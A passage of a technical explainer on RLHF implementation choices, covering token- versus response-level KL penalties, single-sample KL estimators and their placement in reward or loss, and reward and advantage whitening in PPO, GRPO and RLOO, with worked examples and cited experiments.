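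The best KL coefficient was lower with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, at 0.0325 instead of 0.05. The reported explanation is that larger reward models are harder to exploit, which agrees with earlier work. But if the spread of the larger model's scores was about 35 per cent smaller than the smaller model's, the lower coefficient would only have restored the same balance between score and penalty. Normalising both models' scores on the same reference samples before comparing coefficients would separate the two explanations.

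## Charging the KL penalty by token or by whole response

Once the scores are on a suitable scale, the code subtracts the KL penalty. Token-level KL, used in the training step described earlier, penalises each token for its log-ratio. Response-level KL adds up the log-ratios of the whole response and subtracts the total from the score. Both methods subtract the same total and differ only in which tokens receive the penalty.

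Developers also have to decide whether to sum or average the log-ratios, how to estimate the divergence from a single sample, and whether to put the penalty in the reward or in the loss. These decisions can matter more than whether they apply the penalty per token or per response, because some options change the objective and one removes the penalty.

Some authors use "response-level KL" and "sequence-level KL" to mean the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which equals the average of the summed log-ratios whether the code applies the penalty per token or once per response. Others mean subtracting the penalty once for the whole response, which is the sense used here.

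### One response charged both ways

The three-token example from Hugging Face has a score of 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.15. Its log-ratios add up to 0.261, so the KL penalty for the whole response is 0.039, which leaves a reward of 0.361.

The table shows each token's reward-to-go, meaning the reward that arrives at that token and all later ones.

| Token | Log-ratio | Token reward | Reward-to-go, token-level KL | Reward-to-go, response-level KL |
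|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3315 | 0.050 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| 2 | −0.0426 | 0.006 | 0.311 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.6351 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.361 |

With token-level KL, the third token receives its own penalty of 0.095, and the credit from the first two tokens does not reduce it. With response-level KL, all three tokens receive the same value.

### Same average gradient, different noise

With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the two forms give the same policy gradient on average. They differ at token $t$ only by the charges for earlier tokens. Once the prefix $s_t$ is fixed, those charges add up to a fixed number $c$, which multiplies the gradient of the next token's log-probability. Averaged over the possible next tokens $a$, this contributes

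$$c \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) \;=\; c\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) \;=\; c\, \nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

A token cannot affect the KL penalties on earlier tokens, so including them in its return adds noise to the gradient estimate without changing the average. This argument holds for the first gradient step on a batch, while the policy still matches the one that sampled it. It also requires $\gamma = 1$. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition for the equivalence of the two views. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty at the end of a 500-token response would count for less than 1 per cent of its value at the first token.

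Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, measured the effect of the noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone, with no score. Multiplying the summed log-ratio by the gradient of the whole response worked, but the divergence fell faster when they either dropped the log-ratios of earlier tokens or kept them and subtracted the average total of the other responses in the batch. A good baseline therefore matters more when the penalty is applied to the whole response than when it is applied by token.

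### What changes with a critic and λ below 1

PPO's critic already serves as a baseline. In principle, a perfect critic would remove the difference between the two forms, because it would predict the penalties on earlier tokens and the advantage would cancel them. But the critic's only input is the text, so to predict those penalties under whole-response KL, it has to infer the probability the reference model gave each earlier token, while under token-level KL it can ignore past penalties.

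The critic's errors matter more when $\lambda$ is below 1. Using the critic's predictions from the earlier example, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are:

| Token | Advantage, token-level KL | Advantage, response-level KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 2 | −0.007 | 0.040 |
| 3 | −0.045 | 0.011 |

The update now lowers the third token's probability under token-level KL and raises it under response-level KL. A critic trained with response-level KL would eventually learn different predictions. If it added the 0.056 from the first two tokens, it would predict 0.406 before the third token, and the advantage would return to −0.045. Until then, the policy is trained on misleading advantages for individual tokens.

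The problem grows with response length. Token-level KL includes each token's penalty in that token's own advantage at full weight. Response-level KL applies the penalty at the end, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ a token 100 places earlier receives it at 0.6 per cent of its weight, and the rest has to come through the critic's predictions. Token-level KL is therefore the safer choice with a learned critic and $\lambda$ below 1, while response-level KL suits algorithms that treat the response as a unit and have no critic.

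### Summing and averaging

Some implementations divide the summed log-ratio by the number of tokens, $T$. In the three-token example, this lowers the penalty from 0.039 to 0.013. If every response had the same length, a developer could undo the division by multiplying $\beta$ by that length. But lengths vary and the policy controls them, so dividing by $T$ changes the objective.

If the log-ratios of a 20-token response add up to 10, their average is 0.5. If the policy then appends 80 tokens, each as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the sum is still 10 but the average falls to 0.1. The padding reduces a penalty based on the average by 80 per cent without bringing the policy any closer to the reference model.

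The ideal policy shows the same preference for length. Maximising the score minus the averaged penalty gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T_y\,(r(x,y) - \mu(x))}{\beta} - 1\right),$$

where $T_y$ is the length of response $y$ and $\mu(x)$ is the threshold that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. With a summed penalty, the exponent does not contain the length. Here, length multiplies the amount by which a score exceeds the threshold. Suppose $\beta$ is 15, which equals 0.15 times a typical length of 100 tokens, and two responses both score 0.3 above the threshold. Relative to the reference model, the ideal policy favours a 200-token response about 7.4 times as strongly as a 100-token one. Below the threshold the effect reverses, and long responses lose more than short ones.

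This effect adds to a reward model's preference for long answers, such as the one Zheng and colleagues found. A developer who wants to compare KL across responses of different lengths can log the average per token while still penalising the sum.

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. This scales the advantage term and the KL penalty by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change, but each token in a long response has less influence. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead gives every token the same weight, regardless of response length.

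### The case for treating the response as one action

PPO treats each token as an action and each unfinished response as a state. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this is unnecessary in RLHF because the reward model scores only finished responses and each next state is simply the existing text plus the chosen token. They therefore treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action, and include a KL penalty for the whole response in its reward.

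They also argue that researchers developed critics and low values of $\lambda$ for agents that start from random weights, where reward estimates vary wildly. A fine-tuned language model starts out competent and concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. If the gradients are already steady, a critic adds bias and removes little noise. In PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ahmadian and colleagues compared $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase.

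They then compared algorithms on summarisation and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than PPO, multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by the response's total reward minus a baseline. One version used a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. Another, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), sampled several responses to each prompt and used the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. "Vanilla policy gradient" treated each token as an action and learned a baseline, as PPO does, but set $\lambda$ to 1 and dropped the probability ratio. GPT-4 judged the results against reference responses.

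| Algorithm | Action | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (win rate, %) | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B (win rate, %) | Dialogue, Llama 7B (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

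The second and third rows give the most direct comparison between treating each token as an action and treating the whole response as one. They differ by 0.3 to 3 points, but even these rows also use different baselines. The results support the claim that a developer can treat the whole response as one action without losing quality, but they are weak evidence that doing so improves quality. RLOO gains more, but it also uses extra samples and a better baseline.

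PPO's results look weak. Its responses on the Llama dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39 for the vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four responses, so a poorly tuned run may explain part of the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation, and they reported the checkpoint with the highest test reward for each method. The practical benefit of removing the critic is clearer, since the developer has one fewer large model to load and train.

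### The case for token-level credit

Under the ideal policy, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the token's advantage, counting both the final score and the KL charges still to come. The policy therefore departs from the reference model at exactly those tokens where the choice improves the prospects of the response. This suggests that the KL charges at intermediate tokens are meaningful, although Ahmadian and colleagues call them "not meaningful" because no true reward arrives there. Brown and colleagues build a training method on this identity, using the log-ratios to represent how good each token is. On 1-billion-parameter models, their method matched PPO at maximising the penalised score, and an automatic judge preferred its responses. Both methods charge the penalty by token, so this experiment doesn't compare charging by token with charging by whole response.

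Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, apply the idea to GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. An early token has its own KL penalty and also affects later penalties, because it becomes part of the prefix for every later token. Their method computes GRPO's advantage as usual, then subtracts at each token $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. This is the same reward-to-go that token-level KL produces in PPO at $\gamma = \lambda = 1$.

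They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. With the largest model, at 30 billion parameters, their method reached 45 per cent on the 2025 AIME competition problems, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO's usual penalty in the loss and 27 per cent with no penalty. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty scored higher than their method, at 51 per cent to 42. The evidence for better credit assignment is promising for one model but mixed overall.

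Subtracting a response-level penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation made training collapse at all three sizes. Yao and colleagues trace this to the division by each group's standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, this division makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, so a penalty subtracted beforehand no longer has its intended weight. For example, if all the responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. Once a penalty is subtracted, the rewards differ only by their penalties, and dividing by that small spread turns a difference of a hundredth of a point into a full-sized advantage. Response-level KL in the reward therefore suits RLOO better than GRPO, because RLOO subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation.

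### Estimating the divergence from one token

So far the penalty has used the log-ratio of the sampled token. The exact KL divergence at a token averages this log-ratio over the whole vocabulary, and most code replaces the average with an estimate from the one token it sampled. John Schulman, PPO's first author, described three such estimates in a 2020 blog post. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, they are

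$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

The log-ratio used so far, $k_1$, is negative whenever the sampled token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Such tokens must exist if the two models differ, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. A negative value for one token or one response is therefore normal. Only the average has to be zero or above, so an average that stays negative over a large batch is a warning sign.

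Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The exact KL divergence is 0.020.

| Estimate | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 |
| $k_1$, clamped at zero | 0.182 | 0 | 0.109 |
| $k_2$ | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| $k_3$ | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

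The average of $k_1$ is correct, but individual values are about ten times larger than the divergence, and 40 per cent of them are negative. A developer who mistakes the negative values for a bug may clamp them at zero. In this example, clamping makes the average penalty more than five times as large, because it removes the negative values that should offset the positive ones.

The distortion is proportionally larger when the models are close. If the policy gave A a probability of 0.51, the true divergence would be 0.0002 and the clamped average 0.010, about 50 times as much. Clamping therefore over-penalises small, harmless changes the most relative to their true divergence. Clamping only the total for a response does less damage, because negative and positive token penalties can cancel before the clamp is applied. The three-token response has a positive total of 0.261, so its penalty would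 not change.

$k_3$ avoids negative values without this distortion. Under the policy, $u$ averages exactly 1, so adding $u - 1$ to $k_1$ leaves the average unchanged. It also offsets most of the noise in $k_1$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says GRPO uses $k_3$ because it has lower variance and is never negative. $k_2$ is only approximately right on average, and the approximation worsens as the models diverge. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, Tang and Munos found that $k_2$ had a smaller error than $k_1$ with few samples and a larger one with many.

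### Why placement in the reward or the loss matters

An estimate with the right average value can still push the policy in the wrong direction. The average of an estimate $k$ depends on the policy in two ways, through the formula for $k$ and through the probability of sampling each token. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[k] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\, \nabla \log \pi].$$

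If the code adds $k$ to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled token as fixed and computes only the first part. If the code subtracts $k$ from the reward, $k$ is a constant that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$, and the update contains only the second part.

For $k_1$, the formula's own gradient is $\nabla \log \pi$, because the reference model is frozen. This averages to zero, by the same argument used for past penalties. The second part is therefore the whole gradient on average, so putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the right update on average. Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of $\beta$.

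The table gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of A for each combination in the two-token example. The correct value is 0.097. Because it is positive, a penalty with this gradient lowers A's probability back towards 0.5.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.097 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.002 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | −0.003 | 0.100 |

In the loss, $k_2$ gives exactly the right gradient for a single token even though its value is slightly off. $k_3$ gives the gradient of a different quantity, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, in which the two models have changed places. The two divergences nearly agree when the models are close. (Published names for them conflict. Tang and Munos call this one the reverse KL, while other authors call it the forward KL.)

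Using $k_3$ in the reward gives an update with the wrong sign here. The penalty is 0.027 for B, which the policy has already made less likely, but only 0.016 for A, so the update makes B even less likely and moves the policy away from the reference model.

A KL penalty computed token by token in the loss accounts for how a token's probability affects that token's own penalty, but not for how the token changes the penalties later in the response. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient at best. A penalty in the reward includes this later effect, because the later penalties are part of the reward-to-go. Putting $k_1$ in the reward, as OpenAI's 2019 code and most PPO implementations since have done, therefore gives the correct gradient for the whole response.

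### Tests of the four combinations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They checked the answers with a program and computed advantages using a leave-one-out baseline over five responses per problem.

| Combination | Average gradient for the whole response | Training |
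|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Wrong, but still towards the reference model | Stable |

The results match the algebra well. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. Qwen was less affected by the noise, and its stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty. The collapse with $k_3$ in the reward is to be expected from a penalty that can push the policy away from the reference model, although Shah and colleagues attribute it more generally to bias and variance.

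They then compared the two stable combinations on two mathematics test sets and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging over three random seeds. At $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss by these relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | Other sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

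The advantage is consistent, but Qwen gained most outside the subject it was trained on, while Llama gained most within it. Shah and colleagues examined the policies' entropy and divergence but found no explanation for the gap.

One possible explanation is the strength of the penalty. The comparison used the same $\beta$ for both combinations, but their gradients differ, so one may restrain the policy less than the other. Lower coefficients gave better results with both combinations, so the one that restrains the policy less would look better for that reason alone. The policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss did stay closer to the reference model on the only divergence reported, but $k_3$ in the loss directly reduces that divergence.

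Tang and Munos avoided this difficulty by plotting training reward against the divergence reached. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of problems, and at $\beta = 0.001$ the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves. They attribute this to the policy staying near the reference model, where the two divergences hardly differ. In the imitation experiment, where the policy started far from the reference model, $k_3$ in the loss made little progress while the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence. The choice between these two combinations therefore matters most when the policy is far from the reference model.

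Shah and colleagues also trained on stale samples, generated by a policy up to 20 updates behind the current one. None of the four combinations is exactly correct in this setting, but training stayed stable with $k_1$ in the reward or with $k_3$ in the loss. It became unstable with either of the other two combinations or with no penalty.

None of these experiments used PPO with a learned reward model. The warnings about $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward still apply to RLHF, because the algebra doesn't depend on where the score comes from. The measured gains may not carry over, because when a program checks the answers, the policy has no flawed reward model to exploit and the penalty is less necessary. On a code-reasoning task, Shah and colleagues got their best results with no penalty.

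### Corrected estimators

Developers of GRPO-style training have since repaired the loss version. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek multiplies $k_3$ by the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ before adding it to the loss. The ratio equals 1 on fresh samples, so the value of the penalty doesn't change, but its gradient does. By the product rule,

$$\nabla(\rho_t k_3) = \nabla k_3 + k_3 \nabla \log \pi_\theta \quad \text{when } \rho_t = 1,$$

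which restores the missing part. In the two-token example, 0.100 and −0.003 add up to the correct 0.097.

DeepSeek's main concern was tokens that the policy has made far less likely than the reference model. Suppose the policy now gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01. When it samples B, $u$ is 50, and uncorrected $k_3$ in the loss multiplies B's gradient by −49. The average gradient is then 0.49, more than ten times the correct 0.045, and nearly all of it comes from a token that appears once in a hundred samples. With the correction, the multiplier for B is its log-ratio, −3.9. DeepSeek argues that the large multipliers produce noisy updates that accumulate and destabilise training. It also found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that mathematics did well with a weak penalty or none.

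The training library verl offers another fix, which Yao and colleagues call k3+. The code reports the value of $k_3$ but computes the gradient from $k_2$. On fresh samples this gives the same gradient as DeepSeek's correction, the log-ratio times $\nabla \log \pi$. The two differ on stale samples, where only DeepSeek's version reweights each token by its probability ratio. Even this reweighting is incomplete. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out that an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, but Shah and colleagues warn that such products become very noisy in long responses.

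Both repairs work token by token and still leave out each token's effect on later penalties. Applying $k_2$ to the summed log-ratio of the whole response would include this effect, because the gradient would be the total log-ratio times the gradient of the response's log-probability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) does this for language models that do not generate text one token at a time, using approximate probabilities for whole responses. In its tests on Sudoku puzzles, $k_2$ allowed stable learning, whereas $k_3$ was unsuitable because of its exponential term. For example, if the log-ratio of a whole response is −10, $k_2$ is 50 and $k_3$ is about 22,000.

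A PPO run with $k_1$ in the reward needs none of these repairs. The risk comes from changing only the estimator or only its placement, for instance by selecting $k_3$ for its smoother logs while the penalty stays in the reward. A developer can log $k_3$ and still use $k_1$ for the penalty. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward for verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In verl the estimator and its placement are separate options, so a developer has to check both.

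## Whitening token rewards and advantages

Subtracting the KL penalty leaves a reward for every token, and PPO computes advantages from these rewards. OpenAI's 2019 code rescales both the rewards and the advantages with the same short function, an operation known as whitening. Whitening the advantages has become routine, but whitening the token rewards is more doubtful because other settings can reproduce most of its effect and it can change the length of the policy's responses.

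### The function and its two uses

Whitening subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. The function in OpenAI's code, which Hugging Face reprints in PyTorch, can also add the mean back at the end. Let $m$ and $d$ be the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards $R_t$ in a minibatch, the part of a batch that one gradient step uses. The two versions are

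$$\text{mean removed: } \frac{R_t - m}{d}, \qquad \text{mean restored: } \frac{R_t - m}{d} + m.$$

The code restores the mean for token rewards and removes it for advantages. It repeats both calculations for every minibatch.

The table applies each version to the three-token example, treating that response as the whole minibatch. It uses the advantages computed earlier from the unwhitened rewards, to keep reward whitening separate from advantage whitening.

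| Token | Token reward | Whitened, mean restored | Advantage | Whitened, mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | −0.42 | 0.063 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.006 | −0.75 | −0.007 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 1.52 | −0.045 | −1.09 |

The whitened rewards still add up to 0.361, but the rewards for the first two tokens, which were slightly positive, are now negative. The advantages keep their signs and become about 22 times larger in magnitude.

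Removing the mean from the advantages does little harm. It subtracts the same constant from every token's advantage, and a constant times the gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero, as it did for past KL penalties. (This holds exactly if every token has the same weight in the loss. If the code first averages the loss within each response, a token in a short response counts for more and the constant no longer cancels. The effect is small when the critic is accurate, because the mean advantage is then close to zero.)

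Token rewards are different because they add up over a response, so subtracting a constant from each one lowers the total for a 40-token response twice as much as for a 20-token response. That may be why OpenAI's code adds the mean back after whitening, although this doesn't fully solve the problem.

### What whitening the rewards changes

Adding up the whitened rewards of a response with $T$ tokens gives

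$$\sum_t \tilde R_t = \frac{1}{d}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big] + T\,m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{d}\Big).$$

The bracket contains the score minus the KL penalty. Dividing both by $d$ preserves their relative weight, whereas score normalisation changes it. The last term doesn't affect this weighting, but it grows with the length of the response.

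Unlike advantage whitening, reward whitening also affects the critic. For example, verl sets the critic's targets to the unwhitened advantages plus the critic's old predictions. Since advantage whitening already fixes the scale of the policy update, any further benefit from whitening the rewards would have to come mainly through the critic.

Whitening the rewards doesn't give the critic targets of a standard size, because the targets' spread generally grows with the square root of the response length. Suppose the scores already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the responses are 500 tokens long and the KL penalties are negligible. All but one of the 500 rewards in each response are then close to zero, so $d$ is only about 0.045, and dividing by it turns a final reward of 1 into about 22. OpenAI's 2019 code both normalised the scores and whitened the rewards, but its style tasks had 24-token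 responses, for which the factor is about 5.

The divisor depends on the average score as well as on the differences between scores. For 30-token responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, whitening turns a one-point difference between two responses into 5.0 points when the scores average 1, but into 1.2 points when they average 4.5. The critic therefore has to keep adjusting to a new scale as the policy improves and raises the average score, even if the spread of the raw scores never changes.

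### The argument that reward whitening is redundant

Jiacheng Liu, in *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, argues that a developer can get the effect of either device by adjusting other parts of the algorithm. For reward whitening, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whitening replaces each token reward $R_t$ with $wR_t + b$, where $w = 1/d$ and $b = m(1 - 1/d)$.
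2. The return $G_t$, the total reward from token $t$ onward, then becomes $wG_t + b'$. Without discounting, $b'$ is $b$ times the number of tokens still to come.
3. If the critic learns the same transformation, it predicts $wV(s_t) + b'$.
4. The advantage is the return minus the prediction, so $b'$ cancels and the advantage becomes $w$ times its old value.
5. Advantage whitening divides by the standard deviation of the advantages, which removes $w$ from the policy update.
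6. In the critic's loss, a different weight on that loss can make up for $w$.

For score normalisation, Liu multiplies the KL coefficient by the same factor as the scores. Every token reward is then scaled by that factor, and the last one also gains a constant. The rest of the argument is the same.

Score normalisation is "redundant" only in the sense that other settings can reproduce its effect. A developer who switches it off and leaves $\beta$ alone may get a different training run.

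One simplification Liu lists is that the derivation uses $\lambda = 1$, while most PPO code uses about 0.95. This does not matter, because the advantage is linear in the rewards and the critic's predictions at any $\lambda$.

The derivation also requires batches large enough for $m$ and $d$ to be close to their values over the whole population of responses. A large batch removes the random variation in $d$ but not its drift during training. The policy update is still safe if the critic tracks this drift, but a fixed weight on the critic's loss cannot reproduce the effect of dividing by a changing $d$.

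The assumption about the critic in the third step is the most important. The constant $b'$ depends on how many tokens the policy has yet to generate, and Liu suggests that the critic can learn to predict this number roughly. This is enough if every response has the same length, but not if the policy decides when to stop.

### How whitening can reward shorter responses

In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, the policy always sampled 24 tokens, continuing even after an end-of-sequence token. At any given position, every response therefore had the same number of tokens left and the same $b'$. The critic could learn $b'$ exactly, so Liu's argument holds.

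Now let the policy end its own responses. Hugging Face's summarisation study prints the token rewards of one summary whose final score was 4.5. To simplify that case, suppose the response has 30 tokens, the first 29 rewards are zero and the last is 4.5. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.81, so whitening adds

$$0.15 \times \Big(1 - \frac{1}{0.81}\Big) \approx -0.036$$

to every token. The first 29 tokens go from 0 to −0.036, and the last from 4.5 to about 5.54.

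Suppose the policy reaches the end of a sentence and is equally likely to stop there or to write 20 more tokens. A perfect critic's value estimate includes the negative reward for the average of 10 more tokens. Stopping therefore has an advantage of 0.36, because it avoids that negative reward, while continuing has an advantage of −0.36, because it adds 10 more tokens than the average. Advantage whitening cannot remove this difference, because it depends on whether the policy stops or continues.

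Multiplying the length penalty by $d$ converts it back into raw reward points, giving 0.029 per token. A summary 15 tokens longer than another would have to score 0.43 points higher to make up for its length. That is roughly a quarter to a third of the standard deviation of the scores from Hugging Face's reward models.

Whitening doesn't always favour short responses. The sign of the added constant depends on both the mean and the standard deviation of the token rewards:

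| Mean token reward | Standard deviation below 1 | Standard deviation above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Favours shorter responses | Favours longer responses |
| Negative | Favours longer responses | Favours shorter responses |

If most of the reward comes from the score, the standard deviation is roughly the typical size of a score divided by the square root of the response length. It is below 1 for 30-token responses with scores under about 5.5 and for 500-token responses with scores under about 22, so the left column is the usual case. A run whose scores rise from −3 to 4.5 would favour longer responses at first and shorter ones later. If the scores average close to zero and the KL penalties are small, the constant is also close to zero.

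This length effect is an inference from the formula, and none of the experiments described here isolates it. It arises because the function subtracts the mean, divides by $d$, and then adds the mean back undivided. Adding back $m/d$ instead would leave only $R_t/d$, which changes the scale but adds no penalty or bonus for length.

### How the code treats padding

The code adds padding tokens to shorter responses so that all responses fit into one rectangular array. The length effect depends on two details of how the code handles this padding.

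The result of whitening depends on whether padding counts towards the mean and standard deviation. If the code pads the 30-token response to 53 positions and includes the zeros, the mean falls to 0.085 and the standard deviation to 0.61. The constant that whitening adds to each token then becomes −0.054, or −0.033 points on the raw scale.

The other is whether the code resets padding rewards to zero after whitening. An older version of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, masks padding out of the mean and standard deviation. But the function that Liu quotes from it still transforms every position in the array, so a padding reward of 0 becomes −0.036 in the example. If later code resets these values to zero, whitening still favours short responses. If later code includes them when it adds up the rewards, the shift lowers every response's total by the same amount regardless of length, and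 at $\lambda = 1$ the incentive cancels.

A developer can check this by printing the whitened rewards for one short response just before the code computes advantages and looking at the positions after the response ends.

Padding also affects advantage whitening. If 23 of 53 positions hold zeros and the real advantages average zero, including the padding shrinks the standard deviation by a quarter and makes the real advantages a third larger after whitening. The size of the update therefore depends on how much padding the batch contains. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert computes the statistics from response tokens only, then multiplies by the mask to reset padding positions to zero.

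### An experiment on summarisation

Hugging Face compared PPO with and without reward whitening in its summarisation study. It trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. Each PPO run used a million responses in batches of 512, with four passes over each batch. GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Hugging Face trained the main models with four random seeds at each size, but the paper doesn't give the number for the whitened runs.

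With reward whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. This gap nearly disappeared when Hugging Face compared summaries of similar length relative to the human-written one, so whitening seems to have done little harm to quality at a given length. The plot Hugging Face cites for this comparison shows a single seed of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

It is less clear whether the shorter summaries were worse overall. The win rate of PPO models rose with length, and Hugging Face points out that GPT-3.5 may be biased towards longer summaries or that longer summaries may be better. If they are better, the shorter outputs are a drawback of whitening.

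The study does not establish why the summaries became shorter, but the length penalty may be one cause. Hugging Face shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and most of the trained policy's summaries in its printed examples score above zero. The table shows that positive scores of this size favour shorter responses when summaries are about 30 tokens long. However, the whitening function printed in the paper has no mask, and its description doesn't mention padding, so the size of the penalty in those runs is uncertain.

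PPO made the summaries longer than those of the supervised model, so a run that learned more slowly would also end with shorter summaries. Whitening could slow learning by changing the scale of the critic's targets. To separate this explanation from the effect of the shift, a developer could add a third set of runs that divide the rewards by $d$ without shifting them. If those summaries are as long as the ones without whitening, the shift is responsible.

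Reward whitening is now off by default in TRL, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation. The algebra and this experiment support that default for responses of varying length. Developers can control the scale of the critic's targets by normalising the scores and adjusting $\beta$.

### Whitening advantages over a minibatch or a whole batch

Lambert explains that advantage whitening keeps gradients at a similar size from batch to batch. Without it, a batch with uniformly high or low rewards could cause an outsized update. Whitening also lets a developer keep the same learning rate when the scale of the scores changes.

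OpenAI's 2019 code whitens within each minibatch, while Lambert's uses the whole batch. The choice matters most when minibatches are small. Suppose four responses have advantages of −1, 0, 1 and 4, each shared by all the tokens in a response of the same length:

| Advantage before whitening | Whitened over all four | Whitened in two minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.07 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.53 | 1 |
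| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1 |

In the last column, the first two responses form one minibatch and the last two form another. The response with an advantage of 0 gets a positive value and the one with an advantage of 1 gets a negative value, so the update pushes the policy towards the worse response and away from the better one. If the code shuffles the responses before the next pass, their values change again.

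Larger minibatches make such reversals rare. If the tokens in a response share one advantage, the random error in a minibatch's mean is about 0.35 standard deviations with 8 responses and 0.09 with 128. The number of responses matters more than the number of tokens because tokens from the same response share much of their reward. TRL's default of one minibatch per batch removes the difference between minibatch and batch whitening, and the code only has to whiten once per batch.

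There is little evidence that advantage whitening improves the final model. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hardly mattered in simulated control. In RLHF, Brown and colleagues matched PPO's reward with a method that doesn't whiten advantages, but the method also differs from PPO in several other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of whitening. They suspect that an equivalent of advantage whitening could improve their method considerably.

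### Whitening within a group of responses

GRPO also whitens rewards within a group of responses to one prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, while RLOO only subtracts its leave-one-out baseline.

The two baselines are almost the same. With $K$ responses per prompt, RLOO's advantage is the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ that is the same for every prompt. The algorithms differ because one of them also divides by the standard deviation, which varies between prompts.

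If the four responses to one prompt score 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06, and those to another score 0, 2, 4 and 6, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The differences in the first group may be only error in the reward model, but they influence the policy as much as the large differences in the second.

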